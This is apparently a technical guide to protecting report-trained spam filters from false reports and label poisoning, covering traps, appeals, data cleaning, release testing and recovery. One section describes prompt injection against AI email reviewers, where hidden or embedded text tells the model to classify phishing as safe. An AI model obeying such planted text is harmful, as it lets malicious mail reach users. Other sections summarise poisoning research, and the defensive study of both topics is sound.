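Attackers can also use traps to make a legitimate sender look like a spammer, by entering a trap address in a newsletter's sign-up form. Senders can prevent this by requiring new subscribers to click a confirmation link, since nobody will click the one sent to a trap. Traps made from recycled addresses are less reliable evidence because the previous owner may have subscribed years ago. A provider should leave these addresses unused for a long time before turning them into traps, and should never block a sender over a single message to a trap.

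Spammers may try to find the traps and remove them from their lists. Microsoft's data service shows senders how much of their mail reaches traps, according to Adobe's *Microsoft (Hotmail, Outlook, Windows Live, etc.)*. A spammer could send to different parts of a list from different machines and see which parts contain traps. The service shows only a sample of the data, which would slow the search but not prevent it.

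### Language models as first reviewers

A language model could read one message from every reported campaign, so that people would review only the difficult cases. Most of the recent evidence concerns phishing, where the correct label is clearer than it is for newsletters.

The main problem is false alarms. *JEV vs. LLMs*, a November 2026 comparison of four AI systems, found that the systems caught between 92 and 98 percent of phishing emails. But only 65 to 71 percent of the emails they flagged were phishing, and the paper recommends using them to sort a queue rather than to block emails automatically. Its figures imply that about half the test emails were phishing and that the best system flagged 38 percent of the legitimate ones. About 12 percent of the emails that Microsoft employees reported in Bono's study were malicious. With that mix, only about a quarter of the best system's alarms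 would be correct.

How an operator uses a model can matter more than which model it is. In *CT0* (2026), a cybersecurity model asked for a direct verdict labeled all 1,000 test emails safe. Combining six narrower signals from the same model raised its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of phishing caught and the share of legitimate mail passed) to 92.5 percent. A simple check of domains and hosting, with no neural network, reached 91.8 percent. It caught 84 percent of phishing, compared with 93 percent for the full system, but flagged only 0.2 percent of legitimate mail, compared with 6.8 percent. An operator should run such a check first.

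A model's accuracy may also vary by language. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) translated test emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of the legitimate emails in English and 24.1 percent in translation. GPT-4o's rate rose only from 10 to 13.7 percent. Stronger models have since replaced both, but an operator should still measure errors separately for each language.

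#### Messages written to mislead the model

Spammers who report their own mail also write it, so they can include instructions to the AI reviewer. Hasan and colleagues added an instruction to 1,000 phishing emails telling the model to classify everything as safe. The instruction worked on the three models they tested in 1.3 to 12.3 percent of cases.

The instruction can be invisible to people. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) hid text in phishing websites. The text misled all four models they tested, often by presenting the page as research or security training. Their defence marks everything on the page as untrusted, compares its address with a list of genuine ones, and rejects answers in an unexpected format. It cut the attack's success sharply for the strongest model but much less for some others. It also made one small model flag far more legitimate sites.

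For email, the safest response is to treat hidden text as a warning sign and send the message to a person for review. The provider should do the same when the model refuses to answer, since an attacker may be trying to cause the refusal.

#### How AI verdicts affect human reviewers

Bono, who works at Microsoft, tested the company's AI agent for sorting reported phishing. Each of 167 analysts judged 25 emails, and the experiment deliberately included some wrong AI verdicts. When the agent had wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46 percent of the time. Analysts without AI missed such emails 17 percent of the time. Wrongly calling a harmless email malicious had no clear effect.

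Bono concludes that people gain little from rechecking emails the agent has cleared, and the product closes those reports without human review. With this arrangement, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. But the agent made no mistakes on the original test emails, while in Microsoft's larger internal tests it caught about 80 percent of malicious emails. At that rate, reports of about one in five malicious emails would be closed without anyone reviewing them.

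For spam reports, the operator can let the model sort the queue but hide its verdict until the reviewer has answered, which keeps most of the time saved by using the model. Some of the random checks should cover reports that the model has closed, because otherwise an attacker who learns to fool the model will face no further check.

### Appeals by blocked senders

An appeal lets the provider correct a false label that earlier checks missed. Blocked senders can use a Microsoft form to ask for delisting and explain what they have fixed, according to InboxAlly, a company that sells help with email delivery. A victim of false reports has nothing to fix, so the form should let senders claim that the complaints are false, and staff should then examine the accounts that made them.

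When a sender appeals a block, spam-trap hits and a poll of randomly chosen recipients are better evidence than opening rates and "not spam" clicks, which the sender can fake. Someone other than the person who approved the block should decide the appeal. If the evidence is unclear, the provider can deliver the mail to a small share of its recipients and poll them before lifting the block completely.

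### Penalties for repeated false reports

Article 23 of the EU Digital Services Act requires online platforms to warn people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" notices or complaints, and then to stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period. Platforms must judge each case individually, considering the number of unfounded submissions, their share of the total, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, the person's intention. Small companies are generally exempt.

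The rule does not apply to ordinary email. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and distributes it to the public. Recital 14 excludes email and private messaging because the sender decides who receives each message. Pressing "report spam" also differs from submitting the notices the Act describes, which must explain why particular content is illegal. A company that runs both a social network and an email service has to follow Article 23 only on the social network.

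An email provider can still borrow its criteria. Judging users by the share of their reports that are false protects honest users who report a lot, and a time limit protects people who were careless or had their accounts hijacked.

The warning is harder to copy because, although it is fair to honest users, it tells attackers which accounts the provider has identified. A reasonable compromise is to ignore suspicious reports without telling the user, but to warn users before restricting anything they would miss, such as sending mail.

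## Limiting damage in training, release and recovery

Some false labels will get past every check on accounts and messages. For example, a hijacked account with a good history may report a newsletter that no reviewer opens. The operator can still limit the harm when choosing the training data and before releasing the new filter, and can undo much of it later if it has kept the right records.

### Capping each account's labels

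To stop a few users from supplying much of the training data, Bursztein suggests limiting how many examples each user contributes or giving less weight to users who contribute many.

If the training data holds N honest labels and each account may add at most c, an attacker who wants false labels to make up a share p of the total needs

accounts ≥ p · N ÷ ((1 − p) · c).

If a filter trains on a million honest labels and accepts at most five labels per account, an attacker needs 2,021 accounts to supply 1 percent of all labels. Without the cap, one account could supply all 10,102 labels needed. The 2,021 accounts would have cost only about $30 at the 2010 price that Microsoft alleged, so the cap helps mainly by forcing the attacker to report the same mail from thousands of accounts, a pattern the provider can look for.

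An overall cap on labels per account protects a small target less. Suppose an attacker needs 130 false labels on one newsletter. With a cap of five, each account can report five issues, so 26 accounts are enough. If the provider instead accepts only one label per account for each sender in a training period, the attacker needs 130 accounts. This rule is also better for honest users who report often, because they can still contribute a label on every new spammer they see.

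With decaying weights, a user's first label might count as 1, the second as 1/2 and the third as 1/3. A hundred labels would then count as a total of about 5.2, and a thousand as about 7.5. An attacker would submit the false labels first, so the provider should divide the user's total weight equally among the labels.

Bursztein also warns against giving too much weight to the mistakes that users report. If the million honest labels are mostly on mail that nobody reported, and each report counts as much as ten of those labels, the attacker needs about 200 accounts instead of 2,021. Providers can also cap labels per IP address, but Securelist points out that an attacker with a botnet can spread the messages over many addresses.

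### Rejecting labels that make the filter worse

Nelson and colleagues, who attacked SpamBayes, also proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains a filter with and without a new message and rejects the message if it causes too many extra mistakes. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, tested it in more detail:

1. They started with about 1,000 labelled messages and set aside 50 of them, half spam, for calibration.
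2. From the rest, they drew three pairs of samples, each with 100 training messages and 100 "quiz" messages.
3. For each pair, they trained one filter on the training messages and another on the same messages plus the new one. They then compared how many spam and legitimate quiz messages each filter got right.
4. They did the same with the calibration messages to learn how much an ordinary message changes the results.
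5. They rejected the new message if its average effect on either kind of mail was more than three standard deviations worse than the calibration median.

The samples have to be small, because one message among 100 can change a filter noticeably, while one among a million almost never does.

The defence caught every message in the dictionary attacks, which fill spam with huge lists of ordinary words. When attack messages using the Usenet word list made up 1 percent of the training mail, SpamBayes recognised only 47 percent of legitimate messages. That rose to 95 percent after the defence removed the attack messages.

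The defence missed most of the messages in focused attacks, which aim at one particular message. It rejected 7 percent of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25 percent when the attacker knew all of the words. In the second case, the filter still sent 66 percent of the targets to spam, compared with 86 percent without the defence. The quiz messages were probably too unlike the target to show any harm.

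False reports against a newsletter have the same advantage. To catch them, an operator would have to include checked issues of that newsletter in the quiz. Testing all new labels on one sender together would also help, since 130 labels may do visible damage when each alone does not. Barreno and colleagues did not test either change. Both depend on knowing from another source, such as a poll of recipients, that readers want the newsletter.

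The defence also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. It rejected about 3 percent of honest messages, and the share of legitimate mail that the filter recognised fell from 97 to 95 percent. But the share of spam it recognised rose from 80 to 87 percent, perhaps because some of the rejected messages had made the filter less accurate. Training took about 100 times as long, although the researchers had not optimised their program. They also warned that the defence may reject the first correct reports of a new kind of spam, because such spam can look more like legitimate mail than like older spam.

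Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that needs less computation, which recalculates the thresholds for "spam" and "unsure" after each training run. During a dictionary attack, it kept legitimate mail out of the spam category, but almost all spam ended up as "unsure". It would do little to protect a single newsletter from a targeted attack, because such an attack raises that newsletter's score and leaves most other scores unchanged.

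### Removing unusual examples

Many data-cleaning methods look for training examples that differ from the rest. One common method measures each message's distance from the average message with the same label, and another measures its distance from its nearest neighbours. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five such methods. They tested the attacks on spam from the Enron collection, where a simple classifier normally misclassified 3 percent of messages. Adding 3 percent poisoned data raised the error to 24 percent, even though each defence removed the most suspicious 5 percent of messages in each class.

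The attacks worked partly because the poisoned messages were close together, and a message with several near-copies beside it doesn't look isolated, however strange the group is. Koh and colleagues proved that for two common kinds of classifier, under certain conditions, an attacker can do as much damage with only two distinct messages, one for each label, as with more. They also found that stronger regularisation, a standard way to limit the influence of any single example, can make a classifier more vulnerable.

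The 24 percent figure is close to a worst case. The attackers knew the clean training data, the test messages and the training method, and they could choose the word counts of the poisoned messages. People who report a newsletter can't choose its word counts, but their reports are still close together because they all concern nearly the same text. A nearest-neighbour check would compare 130 similar messages, all labelled "spam", and flag none of them.

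A provider can counter this by limiting the total weight of training examples that share a campaign signature. The classifier would then also learn less from a large spam campaign, but votes on the campaign's signature can still block it.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, take a different approach. Instead of looking for unusual messages, their method looks for messages with an unusual effect on the classifier. After training, it calculates each message's gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the message would change each of the classifier's weights. To do much harm, poisoned messages have to push hard in roughly the same direction. The method therefore finds the direction v in which the gradients vary most and scores each message as

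score = ((its gradient − the average gradient) · v)².

It removes the messages with the highest scores, retrains, and repeats the process.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested this on Enron spam with Koh and colleagues' attack method. With 1 percent poison, the worst attack raised the error to 7.3 percent, compared with 13.4 to 20.5 percent for the simpler defences. With 3 percent poison, the error stayed at or below 7 percent for 42 of 48 attacks but reached 13.5 percent for one of the other six. Some poisoned messages had no effect, and so no visible score, until the method had removed others. A third round of removal lowered the error for those six attacks to 7.4 percent or less.

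In these experiments, the number of messages to remove depended on the share of poison, which an operator doesn't know. Removing too many would probably discard honest labels on new spam, because these labels also push the classifier in a new direction. The method's mathematical guarantee also applies to average error. If 130 false labels in a million affect only one newsletter, they hardly change that average, and the method could leave them in.

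### Recent work on false labels

Newer defences deal more directly with attackers who change only labels. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* describes FLORAL, a method that simulates such an attacker during training. In each round, the simulated attacker flips some of the labels that most influence the classifier, and the classifier adjusts to the changes. As the researchers allowed more flipped labels, FLORAL stayed more accurate than the methods they compared it with. However, they measured overall accuracy, which is little evidence that FLORAL would protect a small sender's mail.

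Many earlier checks look for false labels using a model trained on those same labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, found that this weakens the checks, because the model has already learned to fit the false labels. In their main experiment, 3 percent of the labels in a collection of small images were false. They compared each image's label with those of the most similar images and measured how often this check rated a false label as more suspicious than a correct one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The check scored about 55 percent when they used the model trained on these labels to find similar images, and 97 percent when they used a public image model that had not been trained on them.

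An email provider could try the same thing with a language model that has never trained on user reports. It should compare a reported newsletter with similar mail from other senders, because the closest matches will be other issues of the same newsletter, and the attackers may have reported those too.

This check has limits too. After Dey and Islam removed the suspicious examples, about a quarter of the attack's effect remained on three of the four image pairs they tested. Beyond a certain point, finding more false labels did not reduce the effect further. An attacker who knew how the best check worked could also choose labels that got past it. In one comparison, a rival method was better at ranking false labels but left the attack 2.6 times as successful. An operator should therefore judge a cleaning method by how the retrained filter handles the likely targets, rather than by how many false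 labels the method finds.

Filtering out poisoned training data may fail even when the defender knows the attack. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six ways of filtering such data for language models, including some in which the defender knew the exact poisoning method and target, and concluded that poisoning can survive these defences. A classifier trained to recognise the poisoned examples was only about 30 percent accurate, though this was better than chance.

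### Comparing the new filter with the old one

Some false labels will remain after the cleaning, so the provider has to test the retrained filter before releasing it. Bursztein recommends comparing it with the previous version. In a dark launch, both filters classify the same live mail, but only the old one's results determine where messages go. In an A/B test, the new filter handles a small part of the traffic, and in a backtest it classifies stored mail.

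He also recommends a golden set that includes known attacks and normal mail. The provider doesn't release a new filter that gets any of these messages wrong. Securelist raises the question of how long such a set stays current as mail changes. A company that sent honest receipts last year may send scams today, and an outdated label would force the filter to deliver them. People therefore have to recheck the set regularly, without relying on the user reports it is supposed to test.

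A small newsletter shows what both checks can miss. Suppose a provider handles 100 million messages a day, and a weekly newsletter has 1,000 readers there. The newsletter then makes up one in every 700,000 messages. The old and new filters normally disagree on 0.1 percent of mail, and the golden set contains 10,000 messages chosen at random from mail that clean versions of the filter classify correctly. After an attack, the new filter sends every copy of the newsletter to spam:

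| Result over one week | Clean new filter | Poisoned new filter |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 99.5000% | 99.4999% |
| Correct messages in the golden set | 10,000 of 10,000 | 10,000 of 10,000 |
| Messages on which the old and new filters disagree | 700,000 | 701,000 |
| Copies of the newsletter sent to spam | 0 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

The golden set has only about a 1.4 percent chance of containing an issue of this newsletter, so the poisoned filter will almost certainly pass.

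An experiment on malware detection shows the same problem. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training data of eight detectors with false labels. The poison for each target made up 0.06 percent of the data, but the detectors misclassified 92 percent of the targets. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. Against the strongest of six defences, the attack still succeeded on 82 percent of the targets.

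#### Checks for each sender and campaign

To catch the attack on the newsletter, the provider has to calculate the last row of the table for every sender. For example, it could flag any sender with a clean history if the share of its mail going to spam rises by more than 50 percentage points. To catch false not-spam reports, it should look for a drop in that share for campaigns and link domains that the old filter blocked, especially if trap addresses also received the mail.

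Some of these changes will be correct, because honest senders get hacked and start sending spam. To avoid delaying the whole release, the provider can keep the old filter's verdict for the flagged senders until someone has checked them, and release the new filter for everyone else.

A week-long dark launch will usually miss a newsletter that is sent four times a year. The provider could keep the latest authenticated issue from each established bulk sender and run it through every new filter. Storing only mass mailings would keep private messages out of the collection.

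Kaspersky's staff looked for a more general test after poisoning their own filter. According to Securelist, ordinary statistical tests found differences even between two clean versions when the sample was large, and smaller samples often left out the targeted company's mail. They settled on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the filter's scores for legitimate mail have moved on average from one version to the next. They compared clean versions from different periods to learn how much movement was normal. The test then detected most of their attacks.

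Even this measure can miss a change that affects a small sender if the provider calculates it for all mail together. If the newsletter's score rises from 0.05 to 0.95 and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.9 for the newsletter alone but 0.9/700,000, or about 0.0000013, for all mail.

Attackers can also change a score so gradually that comparing each new filter with the previous version doesn't reveal the attack. If a newsletter's score starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.02 with each weekly release, it reaches 0.50 after 20 weeks. The provider should also compare each new filter with one from several months earlier.

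None of these tests detected Kaspersky's delayed attack, in which the poisoned messages carried a timestamp one year in the future. The filter behaved normally until mail with that date arrived. An operator could run test messages with altered dates, but that would reveal only the markers someone had thought to test.

### Personal filters and combined classifiers

If a poisoned shared filter passes all the tests, the provider can still limit how much it affects each user with a personal filter, which learns from that user's choices and can overrule the shared one. Suppose any score above zero counts as spam, and the shared filter gives a newsletter +2. One reader has repeatedly marked the newsletter as not spam, which adds a personal weight of −3. The total is −1, so that reader still gets the newsletter. Attackers can't change the personal weight by reporting from their own accounts.

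Nelson and colleagues thought their attacks would probably work just as well on personal filters. Those attacks send the victim mail that ends up in the victim's training data, so personal filters mainly protect against false reports from other accounts. New subscribers get little protection, because they haven't yet made any choices about the newsletter. If each user's filter learned only from that user, everyone would have to see a new kind of spam before their filter could learn to block it. Combining shared and personal weights avoids most of this delay.

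Providers can also combine several classifiers. According to Bursztein, Gmail's filter in 2018 combined a linear classifier, a deep learning classifier, reputation data and other methods that he did not disclose. Fooling such a combination is harder than fooling one part. However, if all the parts learn from the same reports, false labels can mislead them all. At least one part should therefore learn only from other evidence, such as trap addresses and polls of randomly chosen recipients.

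Barreno and colleagues discuss combining classifiers in a way that adjusts to attacks. The system weights each classifier by its past mistakes. For some versions of this method, mathematicians have proved that over many rounds the combined system's average error comes close to that of the best single classifier, even if an attacker chooses the messages. The operator can also add a new classifier when an attack exposes a weakness. But the method needs a record of which verdicts were mistakes, and if that record comes from user reports, attackers can use false reports to give the most weight to the classifier that is easiest to fool.

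Waiting for several parts to agree would slow the response to new spam, because a part that learns from polls may need a day to collect answers. The provider could instead let any one part delay a suspicious message and require agreement only to block it.

### Reacting quickly to new spam

The checks before release delay the classifier's response to reports. If cleaning the data takes six hours, a dark launch 24 and reviewing the flagged senders 12, a report takes 42 hours to affect the classifier. A longer dark launch would cover more weekly newsletters but add days. Many spam campaigns will be over before the classifier changes, so the provider needs a faster response that does less lasting harm if the reports turn out to be false.

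Kaspersky's DeepQuarantine holds a suspicious message only until the company has updated its other filters, which then block or deliver it. Quarantined legitimate mail arrives late, so the system has to identify suspicious messages accurately even when it holds them only temporarily.

The provider could limit votes on campaign signatures in a similar way. A burst of spam reports might block a campaign for six hours, after which the block ends unless a trap address, a reviewer or a poll has confirmed that the campaign is spam. False reports could then delay a newsletter by up to six hours, but would not affect the classifier's training. The provider must not let the same accounts renew the block, or they could keep it going indefinitely.

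Providers can usually wait longer to act on not-spam reports. If a provider delays all of them by a day, wrongly filtered senders stay in the spam folder for another day, but a false report can't release a spam campaign while the campaign is still running. The provider can still move the message to the reporting user's inbox immediately, because that affects nobody else.

### Recovering from an attack

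Recovery depends on records that the provider started keeping before the attack. For each label, the provider needs to know which account sent the report and when, which message the report concerned, how much weight it had, and which versions of the filter were trained on it. The provider also needs copies of the old filters and their training data. Without these records, it may know which accounts were malicious but not how their reports changed the filter.

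#### Stopping the damage

When a provider discovers an attack, the first step is to stop the filter from learning more. Bursztein advises operators to have controls for delaying or halting processing while they debug a classifier, to know whom to call, and to practise the procedure in advance. In a report-driven filter, the controls should also cover signature votes and complaint rates, because an attacker can still use these to block or release mail if the provider freezes only the classifier.

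Next, the provider can go back to the last filter that it trained before the first suspicious label. This takes effect quickly, but if the attack began three weeks ago, the provider loses three weeks of training on new spam, and spammers who had found a way past the old filter can use it again. Temporary signature blocks can stop some of the spam that the old filter misses. If the attacker spread the reports over a year, there may be no clean version recent enough to be useful. The provider would then have to keep the current filter and make exceptions for the known victims until a new filter is ready.

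#### Removing the false labels

The provider then removes reports from the suspect accounts from the training data. If the poisoned filter's own verdicts also became training labels, the provider must also remove those made since the attack began. It should recalculate users' trust scores too, since some systems will have raised the attackers' scores for agreeing with a false verdict and lowered those of honest users who disagreed.

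In a filter like SpamBayes, removing a label is simple because the word scores are based on counts. In the earlier example, 200 false "not spam" labels lowered the score of "refinance" from 0.990 to 0.543. Subtracting those 200 messages from the counts restores the original score exactly. If the provider finds and subtracts only 150 of them, the score rises only to 0.80.

A neural network has no such counts. "Machine unlearning" methods adjust a trained model to remove the influence of particular examples without retraining it, but they are not yet a reliable substitute for retraining. *MUBox* (2025) tested several of them on an image classifier after flipping 2,500 or 5,000 labels. The methods were given the exact set of poisoned examples, but their success still varied greatly with the type of attack and the settings. One method preserved the model's accuracy with 2,500 false labels but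 not with 5,000. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues, which concluded that unlearning cannot fully clean a poisoned model.

Training a new model from scratch is safer, but it works only if the provider has found the false labels. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that a new model will learn the same mistake from any poison left in the data. The paper presents an unlearning method for cases where the defender has found only some of the poison. The average loss of accuracy was 1.41 percent with this method and 5.68 percent with an earlier one, so it might serve as a stopgap while the provider keeps searching for false labels.

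If a provider suspects it has missed some accounts, it can leave out all user reports on the affected senders and rely on polls and reviewers instead. It loses some honest labels, but far fewer than if it discarded every report from the same period. The retrained filter then has to pass the release checks again, with the victims' mail added to the golden set.

#### Restoring the senders

Repairing the filter doesn't automatically end the penalties on wrongly blocked senders. The provider also has to remove the false complaints from the senders' complaint rates, lift any blocks, and restore access to help for senders who lost it because of those complaints. Otherwise a newsletter's damaged reputation could keep it in the spam folder even though the classifier no longer classifies it as spam.

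The attack may also have harmed senders that nobody reported, like the other charities that shared a mailing company in the earlier example. To find them, the provider can run the poisoned and clean filters on the same stored mail and list every sender whose messages the two filters put in different folders.

Recipients may still have missed messages that arrived during the attack. The provider can move recent ones back to the inbox before it empties the spam folders, and tell senders which dates were affected so that they can resend anything important. After an attack with false not-spam reports, it can move unread spam out of the inbox. People who have already opened a phishing message also need a warning, because moving the message won't protect a password they have typed in.
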